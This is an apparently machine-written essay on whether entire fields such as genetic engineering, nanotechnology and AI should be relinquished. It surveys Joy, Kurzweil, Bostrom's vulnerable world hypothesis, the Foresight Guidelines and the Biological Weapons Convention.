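# Whether a whole branch of technology, such as artificial intelligence or genetic engineering, should be abandoned as too dangerous

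## What it would mean to abandon a branch of technology

To abandon a branch of technology is to stop developing all of it, including the useful parts, because of the harm it might do. This is rare. Governments routinely restrict technology by licensing nuclear reactors, banning particular pesticides and making drug companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, but these rules allow the branch itself to continue. A few scientists and engineers have asked whether some branches should continue at all, most often genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI). Others have answered that nearly every branch has safe uses and that the sensible course is to look for them. The two sides often misunderstand each other because they mean different things by stopping "a technology".

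### Fields, capabilities and applications

A *field*, or branch of technology, is a body of methods and knowledge with many possible uses. Genetic engineering, for example, is the field concerned with changing the DNA of living things. Work in a field can produce a *capability*, a specific power people did not have before. One capability of genetic engineering is making an engineered pathogen, a germ altered so that it spreads more easily or kills more of those it infects. An *application* is one use of a field or capability. Making insulin for diabetics in vats of bacteria is an application of genetic engineering, and so would be using an engineered pathogen as a weapon.

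A ban on making plagues need not affect insulin production, because a factory can make insulin without anyone learning how to make a plague. Useful and dangerous work are harder to separate when a laboratory alters a virus to test a vaccine, since it might end up with the recipe for a weapon. Specialists use the term *dual use* for knowledge, tools or products that serve both good and bad ends.

Recombinant DNA, the oldest of the field's main methods, was developed in the early 1970s. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) outlined how it works. Enzymes cut DNA into fragments whose ends stick to other fragments with matching ends. A biologist joins a fragment from one organism to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy independently, and puts the plasmid into a bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli*. As the bacterium multiplies,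 it copies the foreign DNA along with its own. By 1974 researchers had done this with DNA from a clawed frog, and the bacteria had made RNA, the working copy of a gene, from the frog sequence. Bacterial insulin, on sale since 1982, is made by the same procedure, using DNA that codes for human insulin.

Genome editing came later and changes DNA in place. In the best-known version, CRISPR-Cas9, a short guide molecule matches a chosen stretch of the genome and an enzyme cuts there. When the cell repairs the cut, it either disables the gene or copies in a sequence the researcher supplied. Edits to a patient's blood or liver cells are not inherited, but edits to eggs, sperm or embryos can pass to children and grandchildren, which is why people treat heritable genome editing as a separate matter.

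AI is also a field, and a very mixed one. Much of it consists of single-purpose tools, such as chess programs and spam filters, but the present argument is mainly about general-purpose systems. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) lists writing, coding, translation and image generation among the tasks these systems can do.

To make a general-purpose AI system, developers build a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and have it predict the next piece of text across enormous amounts of writing. After each round of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later ones. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers, on ratings of its replies, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. According to the *International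 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they have also made large gains by letting systems use more computing power on intermediate steps before giving a final answer, above all in mathematics, coding and science. Nobody programs the resulting skills one at a time, so developers often find out what a system can do only by testing it, whereas the maker of a chess program chose its one function beforehand.

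The AI capability that most worries people is *superintelligence*, AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work. Proposed laws define it in different ways.

### Giving up, pausing and regulating

In this debate, giving up a technology is called *relinquishment*. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, defined it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His definition therefore covers the research that leads to products as well as the products themselves. Relinquishment applies only to something that people could build and that somebody wants, so an engineer who drops a design because it will not work or because nobody would buy it has not relinquished it.

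What people would lose by abandoning a technology depends on how much of it they give up. If they gave up the whole field of genetic engineering, they would lose insulin made by bacteria along with any prospect of an engineered plague. If they gave up only the capability to make pathogens more dangerous, they would end research into doing so but could keep producing insulin. A ban on one application, such as germ weapons, would be narrower still and might allow laboratories to keep altering viruses to test vaccines.

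A *moratorium* is a stop that lasts until a set date or until a condition is met. Berg and colleagues asked for one in 1974, when they urged biologists to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards better or found ways to prevent the new molecules from spreading. Ordinary regulation lets the work go on under set terms. A regulator might insist on a sealed laboratory for certain viruses, inspect an insulin plant, or refuse to approve a drug. One law can combine a ban, a moratorium and regulation. Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) describes a US bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system.

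Supporters of the same proposal can disagree about whether it is a ban or a moratorium. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until a broad consensus of scientists held that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the work. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described this as a call for a global ban rather than a temporary pause. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes another signatory, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Because the prohibition would end if its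 conditions were met, it is a moratorium in form, though it would amount to a permanent ban if nobody could ever meet them.

### A short chronology

The question has come up repeatedly since the Second World War.

- 1955: The mathematician John von Neumann, in *Can We Survive Technology?*, considered the banning of particular technologies and rejected it. He was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Useful and harmful techniques lay too close together to separate, he argued, and prohibition ran against the whole spirit of the industrial age. He would have preferred to see nations give up war.
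- July 1974: Berg and ten other biologists published their letter in *Science*. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause that followed the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed it.
- April 2000: Joy's essay appeared in *Wired*. He argued for relinquishment in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the building of devices at the scale of molecules), chiefly because their products could copy themselves out of control.
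- December 2024: Thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are all mirror images of the normal ones. As JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024) recounts, the group included several people who had once hoped to create them.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute released its statement on superintelligence on the 22nd. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among those who signed.
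- September 2026: Lawmakers in Britain and the United States put forward bills to ban superintelligence. The British government will not back the first of them, as Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported.

Hardly anyone on this list asked for the end of an entire field. The biologists of 1974 postponed two types of experiment, and the mirror-life warning concerned one class of organism. The sponsors of the 2026 bills praised the rest of AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar spoke of medical breakthroughs and said that the American bill would not pause all AI systems. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that his British counterpart, Alex Sobel, told parliament that AI promised vast benefits but that a superintelligent system would not be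 a tool. Joy came closest to asking for the end of a field, but even he wrote that his main concern with genetic engineering was the narrow one of an engineered plague. Anyone who wants to abandon a whole field therefore has to show that arguments made for narrower restrictions also justify abandoning all of it.

### Dangerous, or wrong in itself

People also object to technologies on moral or religious grounds, apart from the risk of accidents or weapons. Some hold that altering human embryos offends human dignity, or that anyone who designs new forms of life is "playing God". A person may raise both kinds of objection together. Hardin reports that Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the 2025 statement, called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral".

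The claim that a technology is too dangerous can be separated from the claim that it is wrong in itself by supposing that the technology were perfectly safe. Someone who feared only an engineered plague would then drop the objection. Someone who thinks it wrong to move genes between species would still object, and would object today to insulin made by engineered bacteria, even though it keeps diabetics alive. Decades of laboratory work without a serious accident should at least somewhat reassure the person who fears a plague, but they are irrelevant to the objection to moving genes.

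Some worries are harder to classify. Joy feared that people might re-engineer themselves into several unequal species and so undermine the idea of equality on which democracy rests. This worry concerns danger because it predicts a consequence, but the loss he had in mind is moral and political and cannot be measured in deaths. He distinguished it from his fear of a plague.

The discussion below covers only danger, which can include damage to people's freedom or standing if someone can explain how that damage would happen. It leaves out the claim that a field is wrong even if it harms no one. That claim may be correct, but it rests on theology or a theory of human dignity, and accident statistics or a list of benefits could not settle it.

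### What an answer has to settle

Suppose a government is deciding whether to give up genetic engineering because somebody might one day build a plague. It has to ask how likely such a germ is, how many people it could kill, and whether the survivors could recover. The evidence is often thin when the decision would be easiest. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risk, because few experimental data existed. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" warns about an organism that no one has made, and it asks other scientists to scrutinise its findings.

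The government also has to consider what it would lose. Some losses are easy to name, such as bacterial insulin. Another is protection, because the methods that could produce a dangerous germ also help researchers make vaccines against natural ones. Other losses can't be listed in advance. A government that gave up the field in 1974 would have lost bacterial insulin eight years before any patient could buy it. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that even their limited pause might mean abandoning some scientifically worthwhile experiments altogether.

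The case for a ban rests on how much it would reduce the danger, however great that danger is. If law-abiding laboratories stopped genetic engineering and others carried on, the public would lose the insulin made with it and face about the same risk of a plague, perhaps a greater one if fewer people were left working on defences. Von Neumann thought that a ban on any particular technology would have to hold worldwide, and that an authority able to enforce it could exist only after nations had resolved their conflicts. Joy, writing forty-five years later, thought that verifying such a ban would be difficult but not impossible, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets.

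## The argument for giving up whole fields

Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil expected people to turn into robots or merge with them. Joy had worked on software and microprocessors for about 25 years and had never felt he was building an intelligent machine. His unease grew when he learned that molecular electronics might keep computers improving until 2030, by which time they could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. His essay was discussed far beyond the computer industry. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil cites a *New York Times* report that about ten thousand articles had discussed it.

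### Joy's premises

The essay is long and partly autobiographical, and the argument comes in pieces. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics can all produce things that copy themselves, so a single accident or attack can multiply.
2. Using them takes knowledge, and not rare materials or large plants, so individuals and small groups could cause destruction that once took a state.
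3. Defensive shields would come too late, or would be as dangerous as the threats they guarded against.
4. Companies are developing these technologies for sale, and nobody can cleanly separate the commercial work from the military work.
5. The only realistic course left is relinquishment, of knowledge as well as products.

Joy reached the last step by ruling out alternatives. Besides shields, he considered moving beyond Earth, but rejected it because most people would stay behind and the emigrants might take their troubles with them. He did not consider ordinary regulation, such as licensing laboratories or vetting their staff. Someone could therefore accept his first four premises and still prefer regulation to relinquishment.

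He was also unclear about how much he wanted to give up. In some passages he treated the three fields as wholes, calling them Pandora's boxes that were almost open and saying they were too powerful for any shield. Elsewhere he wrote only of relinquishing "certain" technologies within them. He thought golden rice, which was genetically engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. He also wrote that humanity would have to agree on where it was heading before it could understand what to relinquish, so he left the list of forbidden subjects for later.

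### Things that copy themselves

Joy observed that one small robot can turn into many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose books popularised nanotechnology, had described assemblers, machines that would build things molecule by molecule and could therefore build more assemblers. In Joy's most extreme example, "grey goo", assemblers that escaped and used living matter as raw material might consume every plant and animal on Earth.

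Kurzweil estimated how long that would take. He assumed that living things contain about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and that each machine would contain about 10⁶, so using up all the carbon would take about 10³⁹ machines. Their number doubles with each round of copying, and 2¹³⁰ is roughly 10³⁹, so a single machine would need about 130 rounds. At a hundred seconds a round, that is about three and a half hours, although Kurzweil expected the machines' slow movement to stretch it to weeks. His carbon figure is much too high. Living things hold around 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 3 × 10⁴⁰ atoms. But because the machines double in number each round, correcting the error removes only about fifteen rounds.

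It is doubtful whether anyone can build a self-replicating assembler. In 2000, Joy thought the enabling breakthrough was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has made one. *The End of the World*, a reading list on technological threats, points to early objections by the chemists Richard Smalley and George Whitesides in *Scientific American* in September 2001. Smalley argued that an assembler's fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to place other atoms precisely, and that the atoms would stick to them. In a reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid recalled the 1950s, when futurists promised a nuclear plant in every home, though even industrial plants were barely past the design stage, and pessimists expected Armageddon. Their comparison has held up well as a warning about nanotechnology forecasts.

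Biology needs no breakthrough to produce something that copies itself, because germs already do. But the bacteria used to make insulin also multiply by the billion, and they harm nobody. An engineered organism threatens the public only if it can also spread outside the laboratory and do damage there. Self-copying is therefore a good reason to fear certain pathogens, but not genetic engineering in general.

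Joy's case against robotics depended more on two other arguments. He took one from Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, who thought that in a completely free market superior robots would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. The other came from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy considered him criminally insane but saw some merit in one passage of his manifesto. The passage described people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until society depended on them so completely that turning them off would amount to suicide.

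Neither argument requires a machine that reproduces or a user who means harm. AI has kept much closer to Joy's timetable than nanotechnology has, but mainly as software, without the self-reproducing "robot species" he described. Its progress makes the worry about dependence more pressing than it was in 2000. It gives less support to the premise about copying, since Joy thought runaway copying in a computer network could at worst disable machines or the network.

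### What a small group could do

Joy contrasted the new technologies with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear bomb required scarce materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. He wrote that the new technologies would require only knowledge, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

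Biologists have since shown that he was partly right. In 2001, as Kurzweil recounts, Australian researchers altered the mousepox virus and accidentally made a version that the mousepox vaccine could not stop. The following year, Eckard Wimmer's group in New York State announced that it had built poliovirus from a published gene sequence and DNA fragments bought from a supplier. In 2018, a Canadian group described rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The New York and Canadian groups did not need natural samples of the viruses they made.

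Both groups, however, consisted of trained virologists with good laboratories. A published sequence does not supply their laboratory skill, and even a determined group can fail without it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, also spent years and much money on germ weapons but never produced one that worked. Joy treated written knowledge as all an attacker needs. Cheaper DNA synthesis and AI systems that can explain laboratory procedures may make that closer to true, but it is hard to say how quickly.

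### Whether defences would fail

Drexler had proposed defending against dangerous assemblers with an "active shield" of protective nanomachines that would patrol the living world like an immune system. Joy replied that nothing could stop the shield from developing something like an autoimmune disease and attacking the life around it. He said that similar difficulties applied to genetic engineering and robotics, but did not work through an example from either. It is not obvious what the example would be in medicine, since most vaccines do not spread on their own and air filters cannot attack people.

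Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered Joy with the history of computer viruses. People first feared that viruses would destroy computer networks. Antivirus defences were developed in response, and Kurzweil put the remaining damage at less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He admitted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but thought this helped his case, because people would respond much more intensely to a lethal threat. The speed of the response may matter more than its intensity. A company can send a software repair to millions of machines in a day and restore lost files from a copy, but doctors can't treat millions of patients that quickly or bring back those who have died.

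The covid-19 pandemic tested the premise more directly. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines before the end of the year. This was extremely fast, but the disease still killed millions of people. Joy was wrong to suppose that every defence would be as dangerous as the threat, but his worry about timing was reasonable, and a deadlier germ would kill many more people during the same delay. Boing Boing's *Kurzweil and Joy on the 21st century* (2003) quotes Kurzweil drawing a different lesson from the speed of technical change: the technologies were advancing on hundreds of fronts, so relinquishment would not work and people had to prepare defences instead.

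### From dangerous projects to whole fields

Most of Joy's premises support a ban on particular capabilities, such as making a more contagious virus. Only his premise about commercial and military work could extend the ban to a whole field. If a vaccine company and a weapons programme use the same equipment and methods, an inspector may not be able to tell them apart, so a ban on weapons alone could fail.

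Joy believed the nuclear case had been simpler because governments could confine weapons research to national laboratories and other countries could measure the radioactivity that atomic tests released. He expected a ban in the new fields to need inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a much larger scale, and he saw that inspection would become harder as forbidden work became harder to distinguish from legitimate work. Closing a whole field would solve part of this problem, since any gene-editing laboratory would be a violation. But patients would lose every medicine that depended on such laboratories, and the case for closing a field is strongest where narrower rules cannot work.

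Joy had written that the future would be much less dangerous if humanity could agree, as a species, on what it wanted. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More replied that six billion people plainly would not agree to give up technologies that offered them massive benefits and military power. He pointed out that the world had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Some eighty years after Hiroshima, however, only nine states have them. Joy's more encouraging precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, but that decision ended a class of weapon and left the biotechnology industry in place.

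### Joy's later position

In 2000 Kurzweil read Joy's essay as a call to stop work in broad fields such as nanotechnology. By 2005, Kurzweil reports, Joy had told him in a private email that this was a misinterpretation and that he had never intended broad relinquishment. Joy wanted readers to emphasize his call to limit technologies "that are too dangerous", for example by prohibiting self-replicating nanotechnology and ending the publication of pathogens' gene sequences on the internet. He hoped for light regulation that would preserve most of the benefits, and warned that governments might impose harsher rules if they waited for a catastrophe.

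This is Kurzweil's report of a private message, but Joy's conduct fits it. He had become a venture capitalist and was investing in nanotechnology for renewable energy. In October 2005 he and Kurzweil wrote a *New York Times* article, "Recipe for Destruction", which criticised the US government for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. They asked for restrictions on that kind of information and for a large programme of defences against new viruses. This was a large change from Joy's earlier claim that shields were hopeless.

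It is harder to say whether he changed his mind about whole fields. The essay has enough qualifications to support his later reading, but its sweeping language explains why so many people read it differently. When he endorsed Kurzweil's book, he said they still disagreed about the balance of promise and peril. But by 2005 he did not want to abandon genetic engineering or nanotechnology, even though he was the best-known advocate of relinquishment. Kurzweil names the environmentalist Bill McKibben as someone who did favour giving up fields that broad.

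### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, put the worry behind Joy's essay in a general form that does not depend on a forecast about any one field. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom attributed the absence of a black one so far to luck rather than careful policy.

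Bostrom illustrated the idea with "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagined instead that the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In this scenario, the US government responds by banning nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, which would mean relinquishing a whole field. Universities close their physics departments. The dismissed physicists wonder why, some work out the answer, and one of them tells a colleague or publishes it. Foreign scientists make the discovery independently. Governments then try to confiscate the glass and batteries, but too late to save many cities.

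In this story the ban fails partly because it comes after the discovery and because the secret is so simple. An earlier ban might have worked better, but nobody would have known it was necessary. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to abandon a field in time, because the discovery that most clearly shows the danger may also show people how to cause it.

Bostrom hypothesised that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By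 devastation he meant an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, now more than a billion people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

He called it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also distinguished several ways a technology could devastate the world.

| Bostrom's type | How the devastation comes about | His example | What might prevent it |
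|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states gain a strong incentive to use a devastating weapon | Whichever nuclear power attacks first survives | Global governance strong enough to bind states |
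| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases | Global governance, with ordinary enforcement inside each state |
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | Well-meaning people miss a hidden danger | A physics experiment sets off a reaction that destroys the planet | More caution, provided that nobody else rushes ahead |

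The hidden-danger type has a partial precedent. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. A similar mistake in the earlier calculation could have ended life on Earth.

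### Policing the world instead of stopping research

Bostrom rejected general relinquishment, which means giving up technological development as a whole. He used "technology" to cover ideas and ways of organising as well as machines, so stopping it would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere. He thought this was unrealistic and that, if it succeeded, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. It does not follow that abandoning one field would be as impractical or as harmful. Bostrom favoured avoiding some particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bombs easier to build while doing little to make energy cheaper.

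Bostrom recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. This requires some foresight, which the simple urn model does not allow. He therefore suggested imagining that a ball's texture gives a clue to its colour. He also imagined elastic bands tying some balls together, so that pulling out one drags others along. Links of this kind make it harder to abandon a field completely, because work in another field may lead to the same discoveries.

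If a danger is lasting and no protective technology can match it, delay helps only for a time. Changing people's motives would not help much either. Suppose a new weapon would devastate civilisation if a minimum number of people wanted to use it, and nobody knows whether that minimum is one person or a million. Halving the number of people who want to use it is a reduction of only about three-tenths of an order of magnitude. If the minimum could lie anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, the halving would prevent disaster in only about 5 to 10 per cent of cases, which matches Bostrom's estimate.

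That left Bostrom with policing and global governance. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, that would be about eight thousand people worldwide. Threats of punishment would not deter them, so the police would have to stop them before they acted. Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. He estimated that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. A strong international authority would have to make sure that no state opted out, and would also restrain states themselves. He argued for building some of this capacity in advance, because there might be only hours or days of warning before an attack.

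Bostrom raised many of the objections himself. A despot could use such surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to suppress unpopular ways of living. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never lose power, since no rival state would remain to show people a better way. Even a surveillance system kept on standby would make tyranny easier. Bostrom did not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of his argument, complained that people often misread his conditional claim as a demand for mass surveillance now.

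In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded to a draft of Bostrom's paper by questioning the evidence for the danger. He noted that many people in technology believe small groups are becoming able to do more damage, with guns, germs, computer hacking and other means, but he had yet to see anyone present data showing such a trend. He also cited the legal saying that bad cases make bad law, because rules designed around an extreme and very unlikely scenario may work badly in ordinary ones, and he warned against relying too heavily on governance. The missing trend is a fair reason to doubt that the world is growing steadily more vulnerable, but it is a weaker reason to doubt the possibility of a black ball, which could arrive with no trend before it.

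Bostrom and More objected that the world will not agree to relinquishment, but the same objection applies to Bostrom's own remedies. Decades of negotiation during and after the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament, as Bostrom acknowledged, and a world authority with power over every state would be a far larger concession. If governments did create one, it could probably enforce a ban on a field too. Unlike a ban, policing would let research continue, but everyone would lose privacy, including people with no connection to research. For the near term, Bostrom suggested much smaller measures in biotechnology, such as background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

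## Field, capability or application: where a ban can be drawn

In October 2000, six months after Joy's essay appeared, Kurzweil replied that he too wanted people to give up some technology, but disputed how much. He asked, "At what level are we to relinquish technology?" Starting with the broadest answer, he rejected each one until he reached "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up specific dangerous designs or capabilities while keeping the field they came from.

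### From all technology to particular users

Kaczynski gave the broadest answer, which was to renounce modern technology altogether. He argued that nobody can keep the good parts and throw out the bad, because the parts all depend on one another. In his example, medicine advances only if chemistry, physics, biology and computer science advance too, and only a rich industrial society can pay for the equipment. Kurzweil quoted this passage and agreed that the benefits and risks of technology are deeply entangled, but he disagreed with Kaczynski about which were larger.

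This was an awkward concession to make just before recommending that people remove particular dangers. But Kaczynski's example shows only that medicine needs chemistry, not that it needs nerve gas, which also comes from chemistry.

McKibben's position was milder. As Kurzweil described it in 2005, McKibben thought people already had enough technology and should stop there. He compared technology to beer, saying that one is good, two may be better, and you will almost certainly regret eight. Kurzweil answered that McKibben was ignoring how much disease and poverty further advances could relieve.

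A narrower ban would cover a single field, and Kurzweil's example was nanotechnology. He thought banning it was untenable because there was no central project to shut down. Engineers everywhere were making things smaller for many different reasons, and their work was leading to nanotechnology. He also expected a ban to drive the work underground, where only "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would have the deadly expertise. He said little about how much a ban would slow those people down. They would have to work without open suppliers, published results or most of the trained staff, which matters a great deal for a technology that nobody has yet made work.

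Narrower bans cover only a capability, such as making a flu virus more contagious, or an application, such as germ weapons. A government can also leave the work legal and limit who may do it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire the weapons. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) proposed a similar limit for the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. Scientists could publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why the virus was so deadly, but would share the full sequence only with researchers who gave suitable security assurances. They admitted that asking for the sequence's removal was like trying to get horses back into a barn, because it was already public. A limit on who may see information works only if it is in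 place before the information is published.

A ban at any other level can also include rules about who may use the technology. The weakness of these rules is that somebody has to decide who is trustworthy, and the people left out may not accept the decision.

### Machines that cannot copy themselves in the wild

Kurzweil's main example of fine-grained relinquishment came from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology. Its members drafted the *Foresight Guidelines* at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The central rule is that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." Joy was invited to a session on the draft in May 2000, a month after his essay came out, and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance.

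The guidelines listed several ways to comply. Engineers could make a machine depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it would stop running if it escaped. They could set a date on which it shuts down. They could also encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble all of it, preventing the machines from evolving.

The method that most interested Kurzweil was Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture". Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain that in most earlier designs, including von Neumann's and Drexler's, a self-copying machine carried a complete set of its own plans, as living things do. In Merkle's design, a central computer holds the plans and sends out instructions step by step, and many simple constructors carry out each step as it arrives without storing it. A constructor that loses the signal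 cannot build anything. Freitas and Merkle called the arrangement "inherently safe" for this reason, especially if the computer is a large object under direct human control.

They compared the broadcast method with the inside of a cell, where up to ten million ribosomes build proteins by following chemical messages from the nucleus. But the comparison holds only inside the cell, because a bacterium carries its own DNA wherever it goes. Kurzweil concluded that the broadcast method was impossible in biology, which made nanotechnology safer than biotechnology in at least this respect.

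By 2005 Kurzweil had become more doubtful about the method. He thought it would probably prevent accidents, but that a determined opponent could defeat it. The opponent could alter a constructor so that it kept its instructions and passed them to its copies. If designers gave each constructor too little memory to hold the full instructions, the opponent could add more. Encryption might also be broken, as the music industry's copy protection had been. None of these safeguards would work for "strong AI", by which he meant machines at least as intelligent as people, because the method relies on the constructors being too simple to find a way round it. For AI he could only hope that machines developed within an open society would absorb its values, and he acknowledged that this was vague.

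Kurzweil also wanted two exceptions to the Foresight rule, one for probes that would copy themselves while exploring other planetary systems and one for defensive machines like those in Drexler's shield. He expected that the defensive machines would eventually need to replicate on the spot to keep up with an attack. Robert Freitas thought that factories placed in advance could make enough defenders without copying themselves. If Kurzweil was right, the world would have to permit in its defences the capability it had banned, and Joy's fear of a shield that attacks the living world would apply again.

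Supporters of the rule came to believe that nanotechnology's benefits do not depend on free-living replicators, in which case the rule would sacrifice little. The 2004 edition of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* cited work by Drexler and Chris Phoenix on building things molecule by molecule in ordinary factories, with tiny fixed tools instead of assembly robots. A tool taken out of such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket. The new edition therefore told developers to design manufacturing systems without any self-replicating machines. This is the most favourable case for a narrow ban, because developers could leave out the dangerous capability at the design stage and still do the useful work. Nobody has built either the factories or the replicators, however, so the case remains theoretical.

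The institute was warier of treaties. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, argued that it might be appropriate to add particular weapons made with molecular manufacturing to an arms-control treaty, but that adding the whole technology could be a mistake because it was more like biotechnology than like biological weapons.

### Banning by purpose

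The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, already makes this distinction. It now has 189 member states, according to the UN disarmament office's guide *Biological Weapons Convention*.

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for disease prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes. The article does not list forbidden germs or techniques. A laboratory can justify keeping a gram of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a tonne of dried anthrax spores would be very hard to explain. The bacterium may be the same, so the legal difference lies in the amount and the purpose.

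The Biological Weapons Convention leaves microbiology as a field untouched. Article X even commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, although *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that each state interprets for itself how much this requires. Another advantage of the purpose test is that nobody has to amend the treaty when biologists invent something. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) argues that the test already covers hostile uses of mirror organisms, of germs designed by AI, and of gene drives, which are engineered genes that spread quickly through a wild population.

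The difficulty is that somebody has to judge why the work is being done. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Enemark tested the wording on secret American projects that *New York Times* reporters revealed in 2001. In Project Clear Vision, between 1997 and 2000, contractors built small bombs to a Soviet design, filled them with harmless stand-ins for germs and studied how they fell and scattered their contents. Project Jefferson, in early 2001, was meant to reproduce, in quantities of a gram or less, a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had made resistant to a vaccine. The government regarded both projects as defensive because it wanted to know what an enemy could do.

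Enemark thought the bombs were the more likely breach. The peaceful-purposes exception in Article I applies to germs and toxins, but the second part of the article bans any weapon or equipment "designed" to deliver them for hostile purposes. A man may intend to stir paint with a rifle, he wrote, but the rifle is still designed to fire bullets. He considered the anthrax project probably lawful because it could help develop protection against a known threat. On his reading, the treaty forbids a bomb with nothing dangerous in it and may allow a germ that defeats a vaccine. That is odd if the aim is to limit danger, but it follows from the fact that an inspector can tell what a bomb is for by looking at it and can't do the same with a vial.

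The problem has grown with spending on defence. Enemark quotes a 2004 presentation in which an official at a new American biodefence centre summarised its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse", the same tasks a weapons programme would have.

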